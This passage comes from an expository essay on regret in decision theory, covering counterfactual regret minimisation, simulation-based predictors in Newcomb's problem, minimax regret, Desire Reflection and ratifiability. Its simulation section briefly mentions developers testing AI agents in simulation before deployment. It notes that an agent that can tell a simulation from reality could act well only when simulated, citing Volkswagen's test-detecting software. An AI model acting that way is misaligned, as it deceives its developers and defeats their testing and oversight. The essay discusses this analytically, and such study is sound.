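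The term "counterfactual regret" can mislead in a discussion of Newcomb's problem. Every kind of regret compares what happened with something that did not happen, but "counterfactual" here refers only to the weight r(h), the chance of reaching a decision if the player had tried to reach it. It does not mean that the other players would have moved differently.

### A predictor who moves first

In the simplest tree for Newcomb's problem, the predictor moves first and fills the opaque box with probability q. The agent then chooses without seeing inside, so its one information set contains two nodes, one for a full box and one for an empty box. Their weights are q and 1 − q, the probabilities that the predictor's move leads to each. The counterfactual value is 1000q for one-boxing and 1000q + 1 for two-boxing. An agent that one-boxes with probability p gets 1000q + 1 − p.

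The regret for not taking both boxes is therefore p, which is 0 for a constant two-boxer and 1 for a constant one-boxer. With only one information set, counterfactual regret equals external regret, so how the predictor chose q again makes no difference.

Regret matching converges to two-boxing faster than Hedge did. In the first round it one-boxes with probability 1/2, which gives two-boxing a regret of 0.5 and one-boxing a regret of −0.5. From the second round on it always two-boxes, so its total regret stays at 0.5 however long the game lasts.

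Suppose the predictor also uses regret matching and earns 1 for each correct forecast. The agent chooses at random in the first round, which makes both forecasts equally good, so the predictor still chooses at random in the second. The agent takes both boxes from the second round on, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty from the third round on. The agent expects 500.5 in the first round, 501 in the second and 1 in every later round.

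### A predictor that simulates the agent

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent facing the two boxes. The predictor fills the real opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box and leaves it empty otherwise. The real agent then chooses and keeps the money. If the agent can't tell whether it is in the simulation, all its choices belong to one information set with three nodes: the simulated choice, the real choice with a full box and the real choice with an empty box. Every play of the game passes through this information set twice.

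If the agent one-boxes with probability p each time, independently, the possible outcomes are:

| Simulated choice | Real choice | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | p² | 1000 |
| One box | Both boxes | p(1 − p) | 1001 |
| Both boxes | One box | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | 1 |

The expected payoff is 1 + 999p, the same as with a policy-reading predictor, because the box is full with probability p whatever the real agent does.

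An agent that always takes both boxes has p = 0. If it took one box in the simulation only, the predictor would fill the real box and the agent would leave with 1001 instead of 1, a gain of 1000. If it took one box in the real choice only, it would leave with 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. Its regret for not one-boxing, summed over both visits, is 1000 − 1 = 999.

The gain and the loss do not depend on p, so the regret for not one-boxing is 999(1 − p), which equals the policy regret against a policy-reading predictor. Regret matching with these figures also starts at p = 1/2, but it gives one-boxing a regret of 499.5 and takes one box in every later round.

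### Why the simulation breaks perfect recall

With perfect recall, the agent would know at the real choice that it had already chosen once, but in the simulation tree it doesn't. This is *absentmindedness*, which *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines as imperfect recall in which a player can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before. The tree has imperfect recall because it treats the agent and its simulation as one player. Nobody has forgotten anything in the ordinary sense, since the real agent never made the simulated choice.

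The regret of 999 therefore comes from a formula that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use for such problems in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, not from the 2007 formula. They change the act at one visit at a time, leave the strategy unchanged at the other, and weight each node by the probability that the agent actually reaches it. The result is the slope of the expected payoff, which is 999 here because the expected payoff is 1 + 999p.

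The 2007 formula treats the agent's own moves as certain, so all three nodes get a weight of 1, although no play can reach both the full box and the empty one. It also changes the agent's act at all three nodes at once. Constant one-boxing has a total value of 2000, with 1000 from the simulated choice, 1000 from the full box and 0 from the empty one. Constant two-boxing has a total of 1 + 1001 + 1 = 1003. The regret for not one-boxing is therefore 997, which is close to the right figure only because the transparent box holds so little. In Bell and colleagues' version, with 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, the totals are 20 for one-boxing and 25 for two-boxing, so a two-boxer has no counterfactual regret, even though it earns 5 a round and a one-boxer earns 10.

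Local regret, which considers changing only one visit at a time, can also miss large losses. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and fills the box if most of them take one box. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the box is full with probability 3p² − 2p³. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes. If one simulation took one box instead, the other two would outvote it and the real box would stay empty. Taking one box in the real choice would lose 1. No single change helps, so the agent has no local regret, but it earns 999 less than an agent that always takes one box.

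The best strategy against this predictor is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 choices. Neal calculates that this earns eight cents more than constant one-boxing, because the real agent occasionally collects the extra thousand dollars and two simulations hardly ever two-box together.

### Guarantees without perfect recall

Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, identified cases in which forgetting does no harm. In their dice version of poker, each player privately rolls a die before each of two betting rounds. In the second round, players remember only the sum of their two rolls. A 1 followed by a 5 leads to the same payoffs as a 4 followed by a 2, and the opponent can't tell them apart, so the same act is best after both. CFR still eliminates overall regret and uses 67% less memory. If the payoffs after the merged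 histories are only approximately proportional, the bound on average regret includes an extra term that doesn't shrink with more iterations of CFR.

Outside these cases, a player can get stuck with positive overall regret. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, a player can stop or continue in each of two situations. If she continues, she may have to choose between left and right without remembering which situation she came from. She has no reason to prefer either direction, and while she picks at random, continuing is worse on average than stopping in both situations, so she always stops. She would do better by continuing in only one situation and always picking the direction that suits it, but this requires changing two decisions together, and CFR adjusts each one separately. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) gives a game in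 which strategies with no counterfactual regret can leave a player arbitrarily far below the payoff she could have guaranteed herself.

Lanctot and colleagues exclude games in which a player can reach the same information set twice, so their guarantees don't cover the simulation tree. Tewolde and colleagues explain that CFR is hard to extend to such games because it assumes that the player acted to reach the current information set, and it is unclear whether that means reaching it once or several times.

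They instead apply regret matching to the slope of the expected payoff. They aim for a *CDT equilibrium*, a strategy that the agent can't improve by changing its act at a single information set for one visit, with each visit weighted as above. Every optimal strategy is a CDT equilibrium, but so is always two-boxing against the predictor with three simulations. Finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

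A variant called regret matching+, which resets negative running regrets to zero, reliably finds approximate CDT equilibria. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that regret matching+ satisfies the equilibrium conditions to within ε after on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, while ordinary regret matching can take exponentially long. The paper also shows that a learner can have no regret over a whole run and still be far from an equilibrium in every round.

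Tewolde and colleagues compared several algorithms on 61 problems with imperfect recall. Some of these problems resemble the simulation tree. In them, a developer tests an AI agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well. On 70.5% of the 61 problems, regret matching+ reached the best value that any algorithm found, while ordinary gradient descent did so on 44.3%. On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, the two found equally good strategies, but regret matching+ took seven minutes and gradient descent took 45.

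### Whether the agent could be the simulation

The simulation tree corresponds to an older argument that a causal theorist should take one box. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argued that the agent also exists in the predictor's simulation, so its choice can affect the opaque box without backward causation. Neal made a similar argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

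In his later paper, Neal gives the agent a probability of 1/2 of being the simulation. One-boxing gains 1000 if the agent is the simulation and loses 1 if not, so its expected advantage is 499.5 per choice, or 999 over both. The total of 999 is the regret of a constant two-boxer in the simulation tree. EDT also recommends one-boxing here, so Neal concludes that the case does not directly help decide between the two theories.

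In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend the argument to less accurate predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads and simulates the agent on tails, which makes it 75% accurate. Under *generalised thirding*, the agent divides its confidence among its possible situations in proportion to how often it expects to be in each. It therefore assigns probability 1/3 each to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation. The advantage of one-boxing is then 1000/3 − 2/3, or about 332.7 per choice. The agent expects to choose 1.5 times, so the total advantage is 499, which equals the difference between a one-boxer's expected 750 and a two-boxer's expected 251.

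Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT can endorse the best policy in this way whenever the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, even if no finite number of simulations would reproduce the forecast exactly. Their result doesn't cover Nozick's rule against randomising, because the forecast under that rule jumps when p reaches 1.

The main objection is that all of this depends on the agent not knowing whether it is simulated. If it could tell, the simulated and real choices would belong to different information sets. The agent could then take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, and leave with 1001. Tewolde and colleagues mention a real case of this, the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

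A predictor that such an agent fooled would be wrong every time, which contradicts the assumption that it is reliable. So if a predictor relies on simulation, its reliability is some evidence that the agent can't tell the difference, or at least doesn't act on it. But *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers two reasons why it might be impossible to keep an agent from telling the difference. Perhaps nobody can simulate consciousness, and an agent can tell that it is conscious. Or perhaps a capable agent could always find an experiment that exposes the simulation. The assumption that an agent can't tell is easiest to accept for a computer program in an artificial environment because, as Neal points out, a predictor could copy both exactly.

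Neal also notes that an agent unsure whether it is real may not be facing Newcomb's problem, because the standard version assumes that the agent knows its situation and chooses after the predictor has filled the box. For CDT to recommend one-boxing, the simulated agent must also care about the real agent's money. If it cares only about itself, the gain of 1000 disappears and CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal considers such indifference bizarre, since the simulated agent thinks almost exactly like the real one and can't rule out being the real one.

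A predictor could be accurate enough for the two theories to disagree without simulating anyone. In one of Neal's stories, a predictor forecasts the choices of people in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians with 80% accuracy, perhaps from church membership lists or bowling scores. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction that matches its behaviour, even if the predictor runs no literal simulation. This is hard to accept when the prediction comes from a bowling score. A townsperson has every reason to believe that she is the real chooser, so the tree with a separate predictor describes her situation better. In that tree, a two-boxer has no counterfactual regret.

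## Philosophers' rules against foreseeable regret

Regret criteria in online learning theory measure how well a learner has done over a run of play. Philosophers and statisticians have also used regret to guide a single choice, by asking beforehand what the agent could regret. In Newcomb's problem, she can answer this without knowing what the opaque box holds. If she takes only the opaque box, she will know afterwards that the two boxes together held 1 more.

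### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule of *minimax regret* in 1951, for agents who can't assign probabilities to the states of the world. An act's regret in a given state is the difference between the most that any act yields in that state and what this act yields. The agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, calls this difference "loss" because he found the word "regret" too emotional and thought it would mislead people into assuming that the agent always finds out what she missed.

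With the contents of the opaque box as the states, one-boxing again has a regret of 1 and two-boxing 0, so the rule recommends two-boxing. As with external regret, the million cancels out. Savage gives a similar example. A person must guess whether the odd one among three coins is a penny or a dime, and pays 8 for a wrong guess. He also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. Savage leaves the tax and the bonus out of the loss because the guess does not affect them, and two-boxers treat the million the same way.

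*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno 2021) adapts the rule to agents who may never learn the state. In this version, an agent regrets an act only if she later knows that another act would have been better. A one-boxer meets this condition even if she gives the opaque box away unopened, because two-boxing pays more whether that box is full or empty.

### Two ways of dividing the states

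Savage's definition leaves open what the states are. Instead of "full" and "empty", we could use "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". One-boxing then pays 1000 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays 1 or 1001. The regrets are:

| | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1001 |
| Two-boxing | 0 | 0 | 999 | 0 |

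With the new states, the largest regrets are 1001 for one-boxing and 999 for two-boxing, so minimax regret still narrowly recommends two-boxing. If the agent instead weights the regrets by the predictor's accuracy of 90%, one-boxing has an expected regret of 0.1 × 1001, or about 100, and two-boxing has 0.9 × 999, or about 899. Minimising expected regret therefore recommends one-boxing. The difference of 799 equals the difference between the expected payoffs of 900 and 101, because minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected payoff if the states have the same probabilities under every act.

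The minimax rule does not use the predictor's accuracy. Savage illustrated this weakness with an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, one would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have thought it wise to bet against. In Newcomb's problem, with "right" and "wrong" as the states, an agent who may randomise should take one box with probability 0.4995, which limits her expected regret to about 500 in either state. Savage thought the rule acceptable mainly when the limit it guarantees is small compared with the losses that other reasonable acts risk, but here the limit is about half of what either act risks.

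The choice of states determines the benchmark, because regret compares acts with the state held fixed. If we hold "prediction right" fixed and change the act, the forecast has to change too. The two-boxer's regret of 999 therefore equals the regret in a single round where the forecast changes with the act.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, ask when it is misleading to divide the states by the contents of the box, and when by whether the prediction is right. They argue that dominance reasoning requires states that do not depend on the act. The contents of the box are correlated with the act, but the act does not influence them. Whether the prediction is right is not correlated with the act, since the probability is 0.9 whichever act the agent chooses, but the act does influence it. If the box is already full, the prediction is right if the agent takes only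 that box and wrong if the agent takes both.

Schmidtz and Wright think the right choice depends on whether the agent can influence the contents of the opaque box. If she knows she can't, she should take both boxes, but if she can't rule it out, she has reason to take one. They say they would switch to two-boxing if the opaque box became transparent, because they would then be confident that their act made no difference to the contents. But a follower of EDT would also switch, because her act would no longer be evidence about the contents.

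### Desire Reflection

What an agent would prefer after seeing the contents is central to Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*. He takes his maxim from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He makes this precise with a principle he calls *Desire Reflection*. Let D₁(X) be how desirable X is to the agent now and D₂(X) how desirable it will be to her later. Then

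D₁(X) = E₁[D₂(X)],

where E₁ is the expected value according to her present beliefs. The principle allows her tastes to change. She may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she may not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch.

An agent who violates the principle seems open to exploitation. Suppose she is due to get orange juice the day after tomorrow. She would pay 10 cents today to get coffee instead, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to switch back. A merchant can then take 20 cents from her and leave her with the juice she would have had anyway. Arntzenius concedes that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds something worrying about preferences that reverse so predictably.

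His argument needs only *Weak Desire Reflection*, which forbids mismatches that come only from updating on new evidence. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares the agent's values and initial beliefs, then learns more, but may tell her only what to do. Surely she should follow the friend's advice. Her better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend, so she should trust that self's judgment too.

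Arntzenius applies the principle to a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $10 or nothing, box B holds $1, and Mary believes that the predictor is 90% reliable. Under EDT, taking only A is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, and someone will carry it out an hour later. During that hour she sees what is in the boxes and becomes slightly unsure what she typed. If A is empty, she then values taking only A at $0 and taking both at $1. If A is full, the values are $10 and $11. She therefore knows in advance that she will later prefer taking both boxes, though she now prefers taking only A.

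One may object that it makes no sense to calculate the expected value of a choice already made. Arntzenius replies that Mary still has the beliefs and values needed to calculate it. He also suggests a variant in which Mary shares a bank account with Rosie and is unsure what Rosie will choose. Mary's preferences are then about Rosie's choice, and they reverse in the same way when Mary sees the contents.

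The reversal happens because EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Suppose Mary thinks it equally likely that she will take one box or both, so she also gives A an even chance of being full. Once she sees the contents, her act gives her no further evidence about them. Her expected later value is therefore 0.5 × 10 = 5 for taking A and 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 for taking both, whereas her present values are 9 and 2. CDT uses the even chance before she looks, so its present values are already 5 and 6, as Weak Desire Reflection requires.

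Arntzenius proves that CDT satisfies the principle whenever an act and a causal state together determine the outcome. New information can then change only the probabilities of the states, and a rational agent's present probability for each state already equals her expected future probability. A similar result holds in a world governed by chance if the states determine the chance of each outcome and the agent learns only about what happens before her act.

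However, the proof doesn't show that the states have to be the contents of the boxes. "Prediction right" and "prediction wrong" also determine the outcome once the act is given. An agent who weights payoffs by the probabilities of these two states, and uses the same probabilities for either choice, values taking A at 9 and taking both at 2. She satisfies the same formal condition, but her valuations can be absurd. If she began by thinking both choices equally likely, she would still think the prediction 90% likely to be right after seeing that A was empty, so she would value taking the empty box at 9. Weak Desire Reflection therefore supports two-boxing only if combined with a view about which states to use.

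Arntzenius discusses this problem with an example about baseball bets. He recommends that an agent normally use states that she expects to be uncorrelated with her acts, but he makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where he uses the contents of the boxes as the states. Without the exception, the states would be whether the prediction is "right" or "wrong", and his recommendation would favour one-boxing. A one-boxer may reasonably ask for a justification of the exception that does not already assume that two-boxing is correct.

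### The one-boxer's answer

One-boxers can accept that Mary will come to prefer taking both boxes but deny that this preference should guide her before she looks. What she can expect to see depends on her choice. For each choice, the table shows how she expects to value the two options after looking, supposing she has made that choice.

| Mary's choice | Expected later value of taking A | Expected later value of taking both |
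|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 9 | 10 |
| Takes both | 1 | 2 |

Within each row, taking both is better by 1, and she foresees regretting that difference if she takes only A. EDT instead compares the 9 in the first row with the 2 in the second. Each figure is the value she expects to assign to her act later, given that she performs it. EDT therefore satisfies its own version of Desire Reflection, in which the agent conditions on each act before taking the expectation. A one-boxer may add that she would rather have $10 and regret missing another dollar than have $1 and no regret.

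This also answers the argument about the friend. He will advise Mary to take both boxes whatever he has seen in them, so she learns nothing about the contents from his advice, and her choice is still evidence about the contents.

*Two-boxing is irrational* goes further and questions the two-boxer's aim. It argues that once an agent has decided to take both boxes, the only aim that could justify her choice is to get more than she would by taking one. According to the paper, this counterfactual aim can justify an act only if, together with her beliefs, it gives her an aim about what will actually happen. The two-boxer has no such aim, because she expects to get only the smaller prize. Causal theorists will reject the premise about counterfactual aims, because they think a rational choice requires comparing what different acts would bring about.

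Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, objects to comparing figures from different rows. EDT evaluates each act as if the agent were certain to perform it, so at least one evaluation assumes something that conflicts with what she actually believes. Joyce holds that she should judge all her options by the same beliefs, the ones she has after considering everything relevant to what her acts will cause.

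The one-boxer's answer also has a practical drawback. If Mary could look into the boxes before choosing, she would take both, and a predictor who was still 90% reliable would usually have left A empty. By EDT, choosing after looking is worth $2 and choosing without looking is worth $9, so she would pay up to $7 to avoid free information. Schwarz discusses a related principle for preferences in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* and thinks that defenders of EDT should explain what is wrong with it. They can reply that the principle ignores what the choice reveals about the information to come. That reply identifies the source of the disagreement but is unlikely to persuade anyone who cares only about what the choice can change.

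### Psycho Johnny

Newcomb's problem is an easy case for CDT because two-boxing looks best whatever the agent learns. Arntzenius finds that CDT violates Piaf's maxim in a different problem, which he takes from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead but doesn't want to die himself. Pressing is worth −100 to him if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. He gives himself only a 1% chance of being a psychopath, but he thinks this chance would be 90% if he pressed the button and zero if he didn't.

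CDT initially values pressing at 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so Johnny decides to press. Once he is sure he will press, he becomes 90% confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89 (Arntzenius prints −80), so he regrets his decision before carrying it out. If he instead decides not to press, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, pressing is worth 10, and he regrets that decision too. Schwarz observes that the more such an agent leans towards one option, the more reason he has to lean towards the other.

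EDT assigns pressing a value of −89 from the start and recommends leaving the button alone. Arntzenius grants that an agent who follows EDT may then have no regret, provided that deciding does not change the probabilities conditional on each act. EDT therefore has trouble with information about the boxes, and CDT with information about the agent's own decision.

Johnny's regret does not violate Weak Desire Reflection, however. His figures imply an initial probability of 1/90 that he will press, since 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.01. He therefore has a 1/90 chance of later valuing pressing at −89 and an 89/90 chance of valuing it at 10. The average is 8.9, which is its present value. So an agent can satisfy Desire Reflection on average and still be certain to regret whatever he decides, because he would regret a different act in each case. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, likewise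 warns against confusing Arntzenius's two uses of regret.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Arntzenius's remedy is for Johnny to change his mind gradually, following a model of deliberation that he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It works as follows:

1. Johnny calculates the causal expected value of each act from his present beliefs.
2. He compares each act with the *status quo*, the average value of his acts weighted by how likely he thinks he is to perform them.
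3. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will perform acts that are better than the status quo.
4. He adjusts his confidence that he is a psychopath accordingly and returns to step 1.

The process stops when applying the rule no longer changes his beliefs. If x is his probability of pressing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.9x, and pressing is worth 10 − 99x.

| Probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | Value of pressing |
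|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 5.05 |
| 10.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 18% | −9.8 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |

The two acts are equally good at x = 10/99, where Johnny's probability of being a psychopath is 1/11. Arntzenius gives 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but those figures are not an equilibrium, because pressing would still be worth 1 more than not pressing. Under his own rule, Johnny would continue. The error does not affect the argument.

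In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better than the status quo until the agent is certain of two-boxing, so deliberation ends with that certainty. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the updating rule is continuous. If there are several equilibria, he recommends the one with the highest value. The continuity condition excludes predictors who react abruptly to the agent's probabilities, as Nozick's predictor does when the agent randomises at all. Arntzenius argues that no such predictor could exist if the laws of nature are continuous.

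He calls the equilibrium a *mixed decision*, which he tentatively understands as the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to his acts when he has finished deliberating. Johnny doesn't use a random device to decide whether to press the button. People rarely have such a device to hand, and if Johnny had one, he would face a different problem with infinitely many options. On this view, decision theory evaluates the agent's probabilities instead of his acts, which Arntzenius himself considers odd. Johnny ends up with a rational state of mind but no advice about whether to press the button.

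### Joyce's case against letting regret decide

In his slides *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) separates two versions of the rule against regret:

- *No Regrets (strong)*: an agent cannot rationally choose an act if she knows that she will regret choosing it.
- *No Regrets (weak)*: an agent cannot rationally choose such an act if there is an alternative that she would not regret choosing.

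If the agent evaluates acts as CDT does, both versions rule out one-boxing. Johnny would regret either of his options, so the strong version forbids both, while the weak version forbids neither. Joyce rejects the strong version because he thinks foreseen regret is no objection to an act if the agent would regret every alternative too.

The weak version also has a counterexample, which Joyce credits to Anil Gupta. An agent can smoke a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. People inclined to smoke either one would do slightly better with the other and much worse with nothing. People inclined not to smoke would do slightly worse if they smoked. Abstaining is therefore the only choice that the agent would not regret. But if she is almost certain that she is inclined to smoke, abstaining will probably be very bad for her. Joyce thinks it would be crazy for her to abstain merely to avoid regret.

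In his 2012 article, Joyce argues that CDT already takes account of regret to the extent that it matters. He compares a hasty decision-maker to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she has face down. Looking has no downside, so she should look before she works out the odds and acts on them. Likewise, an agent should wait until she has used all the freely available evidence about what her acts will cause, including evidence about her own inclinations. Joyce's example is another of Egan's cases, in which a brain lesion both emboldens would-be assassins and ruins their aim, but the argument applies equally to Johnny. When Johnny notices that he prefers to press the button, he gains evidence that he will press it, and so evidence that he is a psychopath. He should keep revising his beliefs until noticing his preference gives him no new evidence. He then reaches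 the same equilibrium as before, without any added rule against regret.

At the equilibrium, Joyce allows Johnny to press or not press. Johnny knows that he will regret his choice, but he doesn't yet know whether the regret will be *warranted*, meaning that it would remain appropriate if he knew all the relevant facts. Regret about pressing is warranted only if he is a psychopath, which has probability 1/11, and the loss would then be 100. Regret about not pressing is warranted only if he is not a psychopath, which has probability 10/11, and the missed gain would then be 10. Expected warranted regret is therefore about 9.1 for either act, so it gives him no reason to prefer one.

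Joyce argues that counting regret as a separate consideration would be double counting, because Johnny's present value for pressing already averages over what he would think of it after each decision. At equilibrium that average is 10/99 × (−89) + 89/99 × 10 = 0. A foreseen regret should change a decision only if learning of it changes the present expected values. In Joyce's example, an expert on hot peppers warns you that you will deeply regret eating a bhut jolokia. The warning gives you information about the pepper, and that information is a good reason not to eat it.

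Many people will still think Johnny shouldn't press the button. If many people faced his choice, those who pressed would average −89 and those who didn't would get 0. Joyce applies his view even where the correlation is almost perfect. He replies that people who don't press almost always miss a safe opportunity, and that intuitions about such cases may reflect a familiar bias towards the status quo. His reply shows that the two considerations balance at the equilibrium beliefs. It won't satisfy someone who thinks the poor average result of those who press is itself a reason not to press. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem.

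### When mixed decisions bring regret

Plommer shows that Johnny often cannot avoid regret by treating the final probabilities in Arntzenius's equilibrium as a plan for acting at random. In his example, Tim and Tom are brothers, and a coin toss has decided whether both are cats or both are dogs. An even bet on either species for Tim is fair. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. The value of this combined bet is not the average of the values of the two simple bets, because Tom's species, which selects the bet, is correlated with Tim's, which decides it.

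The same problem arises with an act-reading predictor. In Plommer's example, the agent may open box A or box B, and the predictor has put $100 in whichever box the agent will not open. Opening A also pays an extra $10. Deliberation ends with a probability of 11/20 for A, at which each box has an expected value of $55. But an agent who randomises with these probabilities will never find the $100, so she can expect only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. Once she adopts this plan, opening either box for certain would be worth $49.50 more by her own beliefs, so she regrets the mixed decision at once.

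Johnny's case gives the same result. If he presses with probability 10/99 and his pressing remains as strong a sign of psychopathy as before, his plan is worth 10/99 × (−89), or about −9. Given his beliefs after adopting it, pressing for certain and refraining for certain are both worth 0. Plommer proves more generally that in problems with two acts and two states where the agent would regret either act, she would also regret every mixture. The proof assumes that the probability of each state given each act stays the same whatever mixture she chooses. Switching from the mixture to one act for certain changes what she does only in cases where she would have performed the other act, and in those cases the switch looks like an improvement.

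One might object that the result of a die roll can't be evidence of psychopathy. Plommer accepts that a case could work this way, but pressing the button would then no longer be the evidence it is in the original story. Mixed decisions do avoid regret against a policy-reading predictor, because the act drawn gives no further evidence about the state. In a version of the two-box example with such a predictor, each box and the mixture are worth $55 at equilibrium.

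Plommer's objection applies to mixed decisions understood as plans for acting, and he concedes that it does not defeat Arntzenius's official view, which treats them only as probabilities. He agrees with Joyce that Johnny may rationally choose either simple act, but rejects Joyce's further claim that any mixture is permissible too. Plommer concludes that rationality cannot require an agent to avoid regret in such cases, because she cannot avoid it. This leaves a practical puzzle about how she can carry out a decision that looks wrong as soon as she has made it. Johnny, for example, has a reason to stop if he sees his hand moving towards the button.

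### Immediate, temporary and final regret

Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, considers the rule that it is irrational to make a decision if learning that you have made it would immediately make it rational to regret not having decided differently. The rule covers only the moment after the decision. Pruss derives two-boxing from it, because an agent who has just decided to take one box can see the thousand dollars she is leaving behind, while an agent who has decided to take both has nothing to regret.

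He then describes a case in which every decision breaks the rule. An agent may take one of two opaque boxes, and a predictor has put a thousand dollars in the one he expected her to leave. The predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, an agent who has decided on the first box should value it at $400 and the second at $600. The values are reversed if she decides on the second box. The case is realistic, since a friend might guess that well.

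Either some decisions leave one with only irrational options, or the rule is false. Pruss leans towards rejecting the rule and suggests a weaker one, on which learning that you have *rationally* made a decision never requires you to regret it. This weaker rule is compatible with the two-box case if neither choice there counts as rational or as irrational. In Newcomb's problem, it still implies that one-boxing is not rational, but it no longer shows that one should take both boxes. Even this weaker conclusion depends on holding the contents of the boxes fixed, which a one-boxer need not accept.

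In an earlier discussion, Pruss considers limiting the rule to regrets that last. Someone who volunteers for unpleasant work may expect to regret it while working and be glad of it afterwards. Another example is the Cable Guy paradox. A technician is equally likely to come at any time between eight and four, and you bet on the morning or the afternoon. The bets are equally good, but if you choose the morning, some of it will pass before he comes, and the afternoon will then look more likely. You are sure to regret the bet for a while, even though you have an even chance of winning it.

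A rule against final regret would also permit the choice made by the agent with the two opaque boxes. She regrets her decision when she makes it, but if the predictor has guessed wrong, she stops regretting it once she opens her box and finds the money. The one-boxer still regrets her choice after she opens the opaque box and finds the million.

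## Ratifiability and deliberation as counterparts of no-regret learning

The rule against regretting a decision as soon as one has made it is close to ratifiability, the condition that a choice still looks best according to CDT once the agent is sure of making it. A learner with no swap regret satisfies the same condition, with the frequencies in its record in place of the agent's beliefs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), after Newcomb's problem had convinced him that EDT sometimes recommends the wrong act.

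### From frequencies to beliefs

Suppose a learner has played T rounds. Let f(a) be the share of rounds in which it took act a, and f(s|a) the share of those rounds in which the state was s. Replacing a with b throughout would have gained, per round,

G(a→b)/T = f(a) × [Σₛ f(s|a)u(b, s) − Σₛ f(s|a)u(a, s)].

Swap regret adds up the largest such gain for each act, and none of these is negative. It is therefore zero only if, for every act a that the learner used and every alternative b,

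Σₛ f(s|a)u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ f(s|a)u(b, s).

In other words, no other act would have done better on average in the rounds in which the learner took a.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability by the same inequality. He writes U(B|A) for the expected payoff of act B under the beliefs the agent would have if she learned she was going to do A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every B. If the agent's probability for each state given A equals the learner's frequency f(s|A), the two conditions are identical.

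With an act-reading predictor who is right 90% of the time, the values in Newcomb's problem are:

| | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| In rounds where the learner took one box | 900 | 901 |
| In rounds where the learner took both | 100 | 101 |

Swap regret and ratifiability depend on comparisons within a row, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable act. Under EDT, the comparison is between the 900 in the first row and the 101 in the second. As Skyrms points out, the EDT value of an act A is U(A|A), the average payoff of A in the states where A is chosen.

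External regret averages across the rows. If the learner takes one box half the time, the columns average 500 and 501, and the learner earns (900 + 101)/2 = 500.5, so its regret is 0.5 a round. The column averages are the CDT values for an agent whose beliefs match the overall frequencies. The learner's earnings are an average of the EDT values, weighted by how often it took each act.

The match with ratifiability is exact only when swap regret is zero. A no-regret learner may keep using an unratifiable act in a vanishing share of rounds, as Hedge does with one-boxing. The record also contains no information about acts the learner never used. A constant two-boxer has never seen how often the opaque box is full when it takes one box, so the EDT value of one-boxing can't be calculated from its record. Skyrms finds the same gap in deliberation, where the probabilities conditional on the other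 acts are undefined once an agent is certain of one act.

### Two demons

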